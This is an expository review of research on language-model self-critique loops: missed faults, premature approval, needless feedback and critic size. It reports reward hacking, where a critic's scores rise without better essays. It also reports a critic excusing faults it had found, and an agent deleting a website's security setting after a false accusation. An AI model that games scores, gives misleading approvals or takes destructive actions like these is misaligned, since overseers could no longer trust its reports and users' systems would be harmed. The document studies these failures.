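Most of these tasks have answers that are either right or wrong. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also includes essays and other open-ended work. Its 1,000 problems cover 11 domains and come from sources including the California bar exam, essay questions from South Korean universities, and mathematics and statistics problems from Stanford. Each problem has a checklist averaging 9.9 yes-or-no criteria. One criterion is whether the response identified the main phenomenon described in a passage. GPT-4.1 marks the responses, and a response passes only if it meets every criterion. Six experts with doctorates reviewed 854 of the criteria and judged 96.1% of them appropriate.

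Lee and colleagues tested 34 models for up to five turns, including the first answer. After each answer, the model decided without feedback whether to continue, so the same model acted as generator, critic and reviser. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best final pass rate, 31.3%, up from 29.5% at the first turn. GPT-5 rose from 27.5% to 29.1%. No model gained more than 2.6 percentage points, and 20 of the 34 ended slightly below their starting score.

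Most of the 32 models with stopping data stopped, on average, around the third or fourth turn. Even the best model therefore finished with more than two thirds of its responses failing at least one criterion. That is a lot of false acceptance, though the standard is strict, since a response that meets nine of ten criteria still fails.

Models that stopped later tended to have lower final scores. This correlation compares different models, so it doesn't show that stopping early helps. Stronger models may stop earlier because they have less left to fix. The closed reasoning models generally stopped earlier than the open ones and also wrote better answers. First-turn scores already ranged from 0.5% to 29.5%, and no model's final score was more than 2.6 points away from its first, so nearly all of the difference between models was present in the first turn, before any decision to stop. Testing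 whether stopping early helps would require randomly varying the number of turns for the same model and the same problems.

### Faults the critic does not notice

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the models were unable to fix their answers or only failed to identify what needed fixing. They gave two models the full checklist for each problem, without telling them which criteria their answers had missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's final pass rate was 75.8% with the checklist, compared with 31.3% without it. Llama 3.1 70B's was 48.2%, compared with 4.6%. Both models could evidently fix many problems that they had not identified without the checklist.

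Some checklist criteria may have given away part of the solution, because Lee and colleagues had language models draft most of the checklists from reference answers. Even with the whole checklist, Gemini misjudged some of its answers. Its pass rate reached 94.7% when the feedback named the criteria it had failed. In another test, models received only half of the relevant criteria. They satisfied most of those but continued to miss many of the others.

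A critic can also miss faults because its prompt does not make it check thoroughly. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) returned to Blocksworld with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. They gave the critic the rules of the puzzle and told it to check each move in turn against them and write down the resulting position. They then removed parts of these instructions and ran the loop again on 1,000 problems. In every version, about 56% of the first drafts were correct.

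| Instructions to the critic | Correct after the loop | Model calls | Drafts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a three-step check of each move | 79.5% | 6,100 | 3.1 |
| Three-step check, without the rules | 74.4% | 5,800 | 2.9 |
| "Verify each action", without the three steps | 64.0% | 4,100 | 2.1 |
| A general request to verify the plan | 57.5% | 3,400 | 1.7 |

The last column follows from the number of calls, because each draft takes one call to write and one to judge. With the vaguest prompt, the critic usually approved the first or second draft, and almost all of the benefit of self-critique disappeared. The model was the same throughout, so its size cannot explain the difference. Most of the repairs missing in the last row are due to early approval in the strict sense, since the same reviser could make them when a more thorough critic kept requesting revisions.

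A critic may approve an answer while barely using the evidence. Jin and colleagues replaced each medical image with a similar one from the same dataset and asked the critics to judge the same answers again. The critics still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the right ones. Some of the replacement images may have supported the same answer, but critics that relied heavily on the image should have changed their verdicts more often.

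Critics often miss gaps in mathematical proofs. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a general result but proved it for only a single input. Pandit and colleagues' human experts caught the gap, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning it. In another proof, Seed-OSS-36B accepted a step that dealt with one case and ignored the rest. More reasoning before the verdict can help. On a measure that combines accuracy on correct and incorrect steps, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 out of 100 at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 at its highest.

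### Mistakes that the generator and critic share

More careful checking is little use if the critic makes the same mistake as the generator. Jin and colleagues looked for this problem by having each of their six models judge wrong answers from all six, with the authorship hidden. The analysis adjusted for how readily each model accepted wrong answers in general and how readily each model's wrong answers were accepted by any judge. After the adjustment, the odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own.

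For example, if a model accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, its odds of accepting one are 1.5 to 1. With an odds ratio of 2.32, it would accept 78% of its own wrong answers, and with a ratio of 8.53, it would accept 93%.

The models may approve their own wrong answers because they favour text that resembles their own writing, or because they misread the image in the same way twice. A second experiment points mainly to repeated misreading. When the models answered the question again without seeing their first answer, and so had no draft to favour, they still gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one in 79.0% of cases.

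A model's results on self-critique alone can easily mislead, because it may miss its own errors only because they are hard to find. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own proofs than in those by GPT-5 or Claude. Pandit and colleagues report that GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's proofs, so Gemini's errors were probably just harder to find. Claude's errors were the easiest for all three critics, including Claude itself.

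Related models may share mistakes too. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 37 models on nine datasets and found little benefit when a model checked its own solutions or those of a model from the same family. The paper attributes this to how often the checkers accepted wrong solutions. A larger or smaller critic from the same family might therefore still miss many of the shared mistakes.

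Judging a draft twice can partly distinguish oversights from shared mistakes, because a second reading may catch something the first missed but is unlikely to correct a mistaken belief. Bohnet and colleagues tried this in Blocksworld by requiring two approvals before the loop could end. Accuracy rose from 79.7% to 84.5%, so at least some of the earlier false approvals were probably oversights. A majority vote of five gave almost the same result.

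More rounds of revision do not remove a mistake that the writer and critic share. Jin and colleagues ran a five-turn loop in which each model received its own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the answers that started wrong ended wrong and approved, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended correct. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% because the models also changed some correct answers to wrong ones.

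### Faults the critic notices and excuses

A critic sometimes approves a draft even though its own comments contain a good reason to reject it. Rajasekaran, an engineer at Anthropic, described an example in March 2026 after building a loop for writing whole applications. One Claude agent wrote the program, and another, the critic, used a browser to click through the running program as a user would. Before each stage of the build, the two agents agreed on what would count as finished, and the critic tested the program against that agreement. It also scored the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score fell below its threshold, the work went back with comments.

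In early runs the critic found real problems, but would then "talk itself into deciding they weren't a big deal" and approve the work. It also tended to test only the obvious features, so it missed subtler bugs. To correct both faults, Rajasekaran read the critic's logs, found verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote the prompt. After several rounds of this the critic was strict enough to be useful, although it still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features. Rajasekaran also found it much easier to make a separate critic sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

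The critic was needed for less of the work once the generator improved. The applications were at the limit of what Claude Opus 4.5 could build alone, and the critic found important faults throughout. Claude Opus 4.6 could do more of the same work reliably, so the critic was an unnecessary expense for those parts. The critic still helped with harder parts. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline. In the next review, it found that the record button did not capture any sound.

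This is one engineer's account, not an experiment. Rajasekaran both tuned the critic and decided when its judgment was good enough. When he changed the generator, he also moved the critic's reviews from the end of each stage to the end of the whole build. His account shows that a critic can find a fault and still approve the work, but it gives no count of how often this happened, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new prompt.

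A model can also register an error without mentioning it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into models' reasoning on grade-school maths problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, three DeepSeek-R1 models reached a wrong conclusion in their visible reasoning but gave a correct final answer. They explicitly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6%. A critic that doesn't mention a fault may therefore still have detected it.

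Such silent corrections were much rarer for mistakes that the models had made themselves. On the original problems, when the visible reasoning reached a wrong conclusion, the final answer was right in only about 5% to 11% of cases across four models. This low rate makes silent detection an unlikely explanation for most ordinary false approvals. The difference does not prove that models are worse at detecting their own errors, because the inserted mistakes were in simple sums, in problems that the models could usually solve.

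### Checking the old answer instead of solving again

A critic that only checks each line of a solution against the one before can approve a wrong solution. If the solution starts from a mistaken assumption, every later line may still follow correctly.

In experiments by Lee and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 seemed to review its answers this way. On its first turn it wrote long chains of reasoning, often testing an answer or switching to another approach. After that, the number of reasoning tokens (the units of text that a model processes) fell by 69.7%. In one problem, the model had to work out how many balls, on average, someone must throw at random into three boxes before all three contain different numbers of balls. On the first turn it tried several ways to set up the calculation. By the third it was only checking whether the existing solution looked right. It found the solution "logically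 consistent" and decided that it needed no substantive changes.

Checking an answer should often take less work than finding one, so shorter reasoning is not a fault in itself. It is suspicious here because the model's pass rate was only 8.1% after the first turn and 7.9% after the fifth, so it still had plenty to fix but was putting much less effort into finding problems. More effort might not have been enough, though. When Lee and colleagues varied the limit on Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning length, longer reasoning produced better answers overall but little additional improvement from turn to turn.

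Having the critic solve the problem again without looking at the draft, then compare the two answers, made matters worse on the medical questions. Critics using this method accepted 83% to 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, compared with 68% to 76% for ordinary self-critique. The second attempt usually repeated the original mistake, and the agreement then looked like confirmation. A fresh attempt can expose an error that the critic missed by following the old reasoning, but only if the critic can reach a different answer. Jin and colleagues got better results by having the critic check one visible detail that would distinguish the draft's answer from an alternative.

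### When approval is the right decision

One could object that a critic with nothing useful to add should approve even an imperfect draft, since another round would only use more compute and risk making the draft worse. RefineBench partly supports this, since most models didn't improve when they revised without feedback. DeepSeek-R1 got worse between its second and third turns, with 19.1% of results changing from correct to incorrect and only 8.1% changing from incorrect to correct. These percentages are too high to refer to whole responses that passed, so they presumably refer to individual criteria.

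Planning offers a more direct test, because an external program can check whether a plan is valid. On Mystery Blocksworld, Bohnet and colleagues raised accuracy from 22.3% to 37.8% using self-critique with five votes per verdict. When the program replaced the critic, accuracy was 37.3%. The critic's false approvals therefore barely lowered accuracy, probably because the reviser could not have repaired those plans anyway. On a set of ordinary Blocksworld problems, however, accuracy was 79.5% with self-critique and no voting, and 92.7% with the external program. Some of that gap may come from the program's more accurate comments, but many of the critic's approvals were clearly premature.

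A critic's refusals to approve can also become less reliable in later rounds. According to *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models get worse over successive rounds at recognising the correct answers that remain in the loop. Selection may partly explain this, because a correct answer still in the loop has usually been wrongly rejected already, which leaves the answers that the critic finds hardest to recognise. Even so, self-correction in that study produced a net gain in correct answers.

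The objection is a good argument for stopping, but not for declaring the draft correct. When the critic has no more useful comments, the software could end the loop and return the draft with a note that some faults may remain. Approval is a stronger claim. For the schedule, it would suggest that the traveler can rely on meeting Emily.

Whether it is too early to stop also depends on what the next round would contain. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate was 29.5% after its first answer. One more turn raised it to 30.7% with unaided self-critique and to 70.7% with the checklist.

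## Feedback that is excessive or beside the point

How much another round of revision helps depends on the critic's comments. The first San Francisco schedule misses Emily and Joseph, and none of the comments below, if a critic sent them back, would do much to improve it.

| Comment | Kind | Likely result if the reviser follows it |
|---|---|---|
| "James has left before the traveler arrives." | Invented fault, since James stays until noon | The plan may lose a meeting that worked |
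| "The plan says 'travel to' in one line and 'go to' in the next." | True but trivial | The wording changes, and the plan still misses two people |
| "Each meeting should last at least two hours." | Demand beyond the task | The reviser has to drop Kevin, who is free for only one hour |
| "The order of the meetings could be better." | True and important, but too vague | The reviser has to find the fault alone, and may not |

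The loop keeps running if the critic rejects the draft over any of these comments. A reviser can fix a trivial fault in one round, but a critic that looks for trivial faults can usually find another. No revision can remove an invented fault, so the critic may repeat the comment whatever the reviser does. Invented faults and extra demands are also the most likely to damage the draft, because acting on them can change something that was right. With the vague comment, the critic is right to reject the draft, but the reviser may run out of rounds without fixing the fault.

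*Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) provides some evidence on how vague feedback affects repair. Small language models tried to repair Python programs using the programs' error messages. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, they fixed 50% to 67% of errors where the message named an undefined variable or function, but only 4% to 24% where it just showed that an answer was wrong. Mistakes in logic are probably harder to repair anyway, so vagueness may explain only part of the gap.

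### False alarms that turn out to be true

Critics sometimes reject drafts that a benchmark labels correct. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether short programs met their written requirements, and sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting supposedly correct programs. The most common complaint, in 48% of the explanations, was faulty logic, often without an example that would show the fault. Another 14% added a requirement, 13% alleged an error at a boundary, such as "less than" in place of "at most", and 12% relied on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

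Some of these apparently invented faults were real. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the study with six newer models and checked the programs more carefully. Between them, the models rejected 135 of the supposedly correct programs when the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix. Farrag found defects in 77 of these programs and none in 23, and most of the rest were ambiguous. The last part of this search uncovered 39 of the defective programs, and a model had already named the defect in 29 of them.

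*More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) offers similar evidence from larger pieces of software. Claude models reviewed patches (proposed changes to existing code) and rejected correct ones 27 times. In 18 of these cases, they reported a real defect that the project's official fix also had. In five others, they reported a real defect outside the problem that the patch was supposed to solve. Only one complaint described a defect that did not occur, although two were impossible to verify.

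False-rejection rates may therefore overstate how often recent critics report nonexistent faults in code, although the five complaints about defects outside the task were still excessive. These results may not apply to essays or plans, because a researcher can often confirm a fault in a program by running it but has no such test for a claim that an argument is weak.

### Why critics find too much

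Prompt wording is the likely cause that researchers have tested most directly. Farrag had the same six models judge 424 programs labelled correct and 612 labelled buggy. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. Another also asked the model to explain each rejection and supply a fix, which raised false rejections from 10.6% to 16.0%. With corrected labels, the increase was smaller, from 3.7% to 5.9%. The longer prompt reduced false acceptances of buggy programs only from 1.0% to 0.8%.

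Jin and Chen had found a much larger effect. Farrag calculates that their models' average false rejection rate rose from 41.9% to 60.7%. His own models rejected about a third as many programs when he scored them the same way, so the difference comes mainly from the models, not the faulty labels. Asking critics for explanations and fixes does seem to make them stricter, but with current models the effect on short programs is only a few percentage points.

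Another possible cause is that the critic has no agreed definition of "done". Farrag's labels show how much the definition can matter. In 29 programs, the only defect appeared at a numeric limit, for example when an integer grew too large for the computer to store. The longer prompt's false-rejection rate is 5.9% if those programs count as faulty and 8.7% if they count as correct, although the critics' answers are the same.

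This doesn't show that a clearer definition would reduce needless comments. In a related test, Farrag gave the critics the results of running the examples in each requirement. False rejections fell by 1.5 percentage points on the original labels but by only 0.4 points on the corrected ones, which could be chance. RefineBench's checklists greatly improved revisions, but that experiment didn't count needless comments either.

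Training can also make a critic too eager, as one of Xi and colleagues' reward schemes did, but it can reduce needless comments. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a critic on ratings from people they had told to prefer accurate, concise comments without nitpicks. The critic produced fewer nitpicks and fewer imaginary bugs than ChatGPT. Neither experiment shows whether general training rewards thoroughness so strongly that commercial models comment too much.

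A critic may also comment too much because it isn't penalized for needless comments. McAleese and colleagues tested part of this idea by changing how much an extra comment was worth.

### Faults caught and faults invented

CriticGPT was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 trained to find bugs in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and later rated critiques of the altered programs. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the known bug. Longer critiques were also more likely to contain invented bugs or nitpicks, which OpenAI defines as "small complaints that are unhelpful".

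To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda h$$

where $r$ is an automatic estimate of the critique's quality, $h$ is the number of passages it comments on, and $\lambda$ is the value placed on each extra comment. Different values of $\lambda$ gave critiques with between two and five comments on average. Higher values produced more complete critiques with more spurious claims, and lower values did the opposite.

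The experiment shows that a developer can adjust how much a critic writes without retraining it. Nobody used the comments to revise the programs, so the experiment did not test which setting is best for a critique loop. The raters also answered a single question covering both invented bugs and nitpicks, so the results cannot show whether longer critiques mostly added false claims or true but trivial ones.

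Later code-review tools show the same trade-off on a larger scale. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) presents a tool that filters out comments that the code change contradicts, and compares it with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on a reference list of 1,505 comments.

| Reviewer | Comments that match the list | Listed comments found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview, with various models | 25–38% | 12–20% |
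| Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max | 7–8% | 23–29% |
| Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 13% |

Claude Code with Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max found more of the listed comments than OpenCodeReview, but made about 12 unmatched comments for every match, compared with two or three for OpenCodeReview. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 also made more unmatched comments per match than OpenCodeReview, but found no more of the listed comments, so making more comments doesn't always improve detection. OpenCodeReview's developers ran this comparison, and an unmatched comment may describe a real fault that the list omits.

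A critic can make many comments and still miss the fault that matters. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested code-review agents on 584 sets of code changes, each with a known defect, and the strongest agent found only about a third of the defects. An earlier version of the benchmark, *CR-Bench* (2026), reports that engineers found that noisy comments made them less productive.

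The trade-off is much milder for short, self-contained functions. Farrag's critics caught about 99% of the buggy ones, so stricter critics could hardly have caught more. Farrag also cites a hardware-design benchmark on which twelve models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct designs, while eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of faulty ones. On tasks like these, the strictest critics raise many more false alarms but catch almost no more faults.

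If a critic's error rates stay constant, false alarms also make up a growing share of its rejections as revision improves the drafts. At Farrag's corrected rates for the longer prompt, a critic reviewing 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, would reject about ten correctly and five wrongly. If only one were buggy, the critic would reject one correctly and about six wrongly.

### What needless rounds do to the draft

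Most unnecessary edits to a program leave it working. Farrag ran 121 fixes that critics proposed for programs in which he had found no defect, and 35 (29%) failed the tests or did not run. When the fault was real, 93% of the proposed fixes worked.

The danger is greater when the reviser cannot check the complaint. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, had AI agents complete or inherit correct work, then falsely blamed that work for a later problem. The agents could not access the evidence that would have settled the matter. Across 14 models, they damaged the work in 12.5% to 60% of runs. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted a website's security certificate setting after recognising that this would disable secure connections. The accusations came from simulated colleagues and project files, so the experiment does not measure how often critics invent faults.

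A comment can also become false because the reviser has already fixed the fault it describes. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model 27 correct programs, five times each, and let it revise them or return them unchanged. The model broke 4 of the 135 copies when it was given an accurate report of the current program's test results, and 34 when the report described faults in an earlier, wrong version.

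Even irrelevant text did some harm. The model broke 17 copies when given neutral filler as long as the outdated report, compared with 10 when given no report. The difference between the outdated report and the filler could be due to chance after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between the outdated and accurate reports is larger and more reliable. In one task, a smaller Qwen model had to write a cipher that shifts letters by four places. An outdated report about a version that shifted them by twelve made the model restore the old error in all five attempts.

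Gao and colleagues also forced the smaller model to revise programs three times, even if they were already correct. With detailed test reports, 82.0% of programs were correct after the first round, 67.3% after the second and 69.3% after the third. By the end, 16% of the runs had produced a correct program and then revised it into an incorrect one. When the feedback was only pass or fail, the figures were 70%, 70% and 72%, so extra rounds do not always make programs worse.

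How the software handles a reply can add to the damage. In the experiment with correct programs, the smaller model broke five copies despite having accurate reports. Each time, it replied only that it was done. The software was designed to receive a program, so it treated the reply as a failed revision.

McAndrews found larger losses from forced rounds of revision. He tested models with one to three billion parameters on the 164 HumanEval problems, running each program against the benchmark's tests and giving the results to the reviser. The table compares forced revision with early stopping, which ended the loop as soon as a program passed its tests.

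| Generator and reviser | First drafts that passed | Net change in forced rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Passing first drafts later broken | Passed with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B | 69 | −6, −7, −22 | 43 | 99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B in both roles | 76 | −7, −9, −13 | 33 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, with a separate analysis step | 78 | −10, −14, −14 | 45 | 102 |
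| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B in both roles | 132 | −7, −10, 0 | 19 | 136 |

Every forced round broke at least as many programs as it fixed. If the changes in the first row add up from round to round, 34 of the 164 programs passed at the end, compared with 99 when the loop could stop early. The model trained specifically for code broke 14% of its correct programs, compared with 43% to 62% for the other models.

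These figures come from single runs, and scores for the same pipeline typically varied by about three problems between runs, so the smaller losses are less certain than the loss of 22. Early stopping also had an unusual advantage, because the tests that ended the loop also determined the score. Most importantly for the claim about excessive feedback, no critic judged the drafts. The pipeline with an analysis step used a model to explain failures, but the software still relied on the tests to judge the drafts. The study therefore shows what can happen when weak models must keep revising, but provides little evidence of how often a critic would make them do so.

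Other revisers do much less damage. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), revision broke 5.0% of solutions and fixed 10.4%, as measured by private tests. On public tests, it broke 1.2% and fixed 17.0%. But correctness tests can miss damage. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, warns that repeated, open-ended requests to improve a program can make it less secure.

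Keeping the best version so far protects it from a bad revision, but bad advice can still waste the remaining rounds. In *The Critic Can Hurt*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a search for the best settings for a machine-learning system, in which a language model criticised earlier results and chose which of 96 configurations to try next. The search allowed eight tries and kept the best. When Llama 3.1 8B made the choices, the search did worse than random selection on seven of eight datasets. On the worst of these, the measure of accuracy (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.93 to 0.68. Most losses were much smaller, and the harm largely disappeared on three datasets that the researchers retested with more configurations and 20 tries.

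In simulations, scattered errors cost little because they were no worse than random tries. Errors that kept pointing in the wrong direction cost more. A simple model explains the difference. Suppose that a good recommendation, which comes with probability $q$, is worth $m$ random tries, and that a systematically bad one, with probability $\beta$, is worth none. Any other recommendation is worth one. The critic can then improve on random search only if

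$$q(m-1) > \beta$$

If one in ten of a critic's recommendations is good, and a good one is worth three random tries, the critic stops being useful once more than one in five of its recommendations is systematically bad. Du and colleagues present staying below this kind of threshold as necessary but not sufficient for the critic to be useful. Because the same model call criticised the results and chose the next try, the experiment cannot show whether poor criticism or poor choices caused the losses.

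### Scores that rise without better work

A critic's scores can keep rising after the work has stopped improving. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise 23 college application essays for five rounds. The same model wrote the revisions and, under another prompt, scored each version and suggested changes. Three human annotators rated each version by the same criteria, and no annotator saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

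With GPT-3.5, the critic's scores rose well above the human ratings and stayed high, even as the human ratings fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas in which both the critic's scores and the human ratings showed continued improvement. Human ratings for depth of ideas, use of detail and style levelled off after one revision or declined in the last few. With GPT-4, the critic's scores were still too high, but the human ratings rose towards the end.

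The inflated scores seem to depend on what the critic had seen. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that read each essay without the earlier drafts and comments gave scores close to the human ratings. The gap between the critic's scores and the human ratings was also no longer statistically significant when the critic and reviser saw different amounts of that history. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the critic and reviser to misread the scoring criteria in the same way.

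An inflated score can cause early approval in a loop that stops at a score threshold, and needless rounds in a loop that continues as long as the score rises. The models in the experiment are old, but its results are a good reason not to treat a rising score as evidence that the last round helped.

### Whether revision is endless

Revision that adds nothing is not necessarily endless. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts from ICML, a machine-learning conference, ten times each. The researchers measured $\Delta_t$, the number of characters changed between successive versions as a share of the text's length. At the model's default settings, the average followed the curve

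$$\Delta_t \approx A e^{-kt} + c$$

with $A = 0.0585$, $k = 0.923$ and $c = 0.0070$. The part above the floor $c$ therefore shrank by about 60% from one round to the next. In an abstract of 1,500 characters, the floor amounts to about ten characters a round.

The model often kept making small changes to an abstract after returning it unchanged. It returned 94% of abstracts completely unchanged at least once, but still changed 44% in the last round. With settings that reduce random variation, it changed 8% in the last round.

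The small edits do not seem to have made the abstracts worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the original, first revision and final version of ten abstracts, and preferred the final version every time. But the sample was small and there were no human judges. GPT-5.5 had also been prompted to preserve every claim and number, which may have kept it from making larger changes.

The study had no separate critic, and the model had no way to mark the abstract as finished. It shows that the text settled, but not whether a critic would have run out of comments. A critic could keep listing trivial faults while the reviser changes only a few characters each time. In Shrivastava's experiment, the critic's approval never ended the loop early, even though the drafts for at least one question had almost stopped changing. A critic may also have no comments on a text that a reviser would still change if asked.

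The edits in this study soon became very small, so "endless" describes them poorly. To find out whether the comments would also end, a study would need a critic that is free to say that nothing needs to change, and a loop without a low limit on rounds.

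## Does a larger critic judge drafts better?

The common claim about critic size combines four statements:

- Small critics miss more faults than large ones.
- A critic that misses a fault approves the draft.
- Large critics find more to comment on.
- Their extra comments are needless.

Any of these can be true without the others. A small critic could overlook the two missed meetings in the San Francisco schedule and still reject the plan over its wording. A large one could make three times as many comments, all of them worth acting on. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which critics judge finished drafts that nobody revises, so a reviser's mistakes can't affect the results.

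### Early findings on scale

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained five OpenAI models of differing capability to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. One critique, for example, was that a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom when it was set in a video game. Human raters found the larger models' critiques helpful more often.

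The larger models' own summaries were also harder to criticise. Raters found no fault in under 15% of the weakest models' summaries, but in over 30% of the strongest models'. Skill at criticism improved faster, so larger models were still better at finding faults in their own summaries. The trend was less consistent on synthetic tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers.

Because the five models had different training data, Saunders and colleagues measured scale by how well each one predicted human-written examples, not by parameter count. Their program also required a critique of every summary, even a perfect one, so the results don't show whether a larger critic is better at recognising when it has nothing to add.

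In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested how well Google's PaLM 2 models, which come in five sizes, judge answers. Larger models were better at judging their own answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, every size did about as well as guessing.

Luo and colleagues suggest that the two sets produce different kinds of error. In one maths problem, a shopper uses a $2 coupon to buy a $4 four-pack of razors and gets a second pack free. The largest PaLM 2 model counted the price of both packs and answered 75 cents a razor. When it judged this answer, it noticed the mistake and worked out the correct price, 25 cents, from the information in the question.

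A false claim that a model learned in training is much harder to catch by rereading. Suppose a model has learned that people use only a tenth of their brains. An answer that repeats this is consistent with the question and with itself, and the model has only the same mistaken information to check it against. A larger critic will do better only if it has learned the correct fact.

The largest PaLM 2 model did beat chance on the main TruthfulQA test, which included answers by other models. This fits the explanation, since the PaLM 2 model may not have shared those models' false beliefs. But Luo and colleagues favored questions where the right answer came up about as often as the most common wrong one. A firm false belief would produce the wrong answer almost every time, so this selection should have removed many of the questions the explanation covers. The repeated misreadings that Jin and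 colleagues found with medical images are better evidence that rereading can fail in this way.

### False acceptance and false rejection by size

Larger critics seem less likely to reject good work, but they aren't reliably less likely to accept bad work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* compares 21 models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. False rejections consistently fell as size increased. False acceptances followed no consistent pattern and often rose, for instance when DeepSeek models judged answers by other members of their family. A critic with fewer false rejections and more false acceptances approves more good drafts and more bad ones, so it would usually end a loop sooner than a smaller critic, contrary to the common claim.

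Harder drafts probably don't explain the rise within families. Each model judged answers from every other member of its family but not its own, so the largest critic judged only smaller models' answers and the smallest only larger models'. Weaker models' errors are usually easier to catch, which should have helped the largest critics. However, the researchers discarded replies with no verdict in the required format. In a real loop, such a reply would often lead to another round, and small models probably produce more of them.

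Older results also show no steady improvement with size. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *CRITICBENCH*, had 17 models judge a fixed set of answers, 51.6% of them wrong. They scored the verdicts by

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of rejected answers that were wrong and $R$ is the share of wrong answers that the critic rejected. The table shows the scores, out of 100, for three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and for Auto-J, a model trained to write critiques.

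| Critic | Verdict only | Analysis, then verdict | Worked examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, 7B | 60.5 | 46.8 | 42.3 |
| Llama 2 chat, 13B | 58.4 | 42.9 | 47.8 |
| Llama 2 chat, 70B | 67.6 | 53.2 | 59.9 |
| Auto-J, 13B | not tested | 65.3 | not tested |

The 70B model did best of the three Llama models under every prompt, but the 13B model did worse than the 7B model under two of the prompts. When the critics wrote an analysis first, Auto-J beat a model five times its size, so training can matter more than parameter count.

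A critic can also raise its score by rejecting more answers. One that rejected every answer would have $P = 0.516$ and $R = 1$, for a score of about 68, slightly above the best Llama result in the table. The 70B model may have judged answers better than the smaller models did, or it may only have rejected more of them.

Changing the prompt can make the same critic seem much more lenient. Vicuna-13B rejected 22% of the answers when Lin and colleagues asked only for a verdict, and 4.8% when they asked for an analysis first. Since 51.6% of the answers were wrong, it must have accepted at least 57% of the wrong ones with the first prompt and at least 91% with the second. A developer who tried only the second prompt might conclude that 13B critics approve almost everything.

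Some comparisons fit the common claim. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) checked by hand 100 verdicts on maths answers from each of three models. Google's Gemma 2 27B was too permissive and never rejected a correct answer. GPT-4o, which is probably much larger, never accepted a wrong answer but rejected a relatively high share of correct ones. However, the two models come from different companies, and both were given the correct answer, which a critic in a loop usually doesn't have.

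Large critics can be too lenient as well. In *OSReward* (2026), models judged whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer, and most of them accepted too much. The stricter judges included both GPT-5.2 and a version of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's lightest range of models. Every judge's most common error was accepting an incomplete task. *SLMJury* (2026) found a similar bias in its three best small judges, with false acceptances making up 60% to 65% of their errors. That share also depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with, so it doesn't show that small judges are more lenient than large ones.

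### The difficulty of the drafts and the critic's training

People often use a larger model as both generator and critic, which changes the critic and also makes the drafts harder to judge. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separated these effects by having 15 models judge answers from all 15. The table combines its results with the comparison of model families.

| Change | False acceptance | False rejection | Source |
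|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic in the same family | Inconsistent, often rises | Falls | *When Does Verification Pay Off?* |
| Reasoning training, for critics judging their own answers | Rises | Falls | *When Does Verification Pay Off?* |
| Stronger generator | Rises sharply | Falls slightly | Zhou and colleagues |
| Harder question | No clear trend | Rises | Zhou and colleagues |

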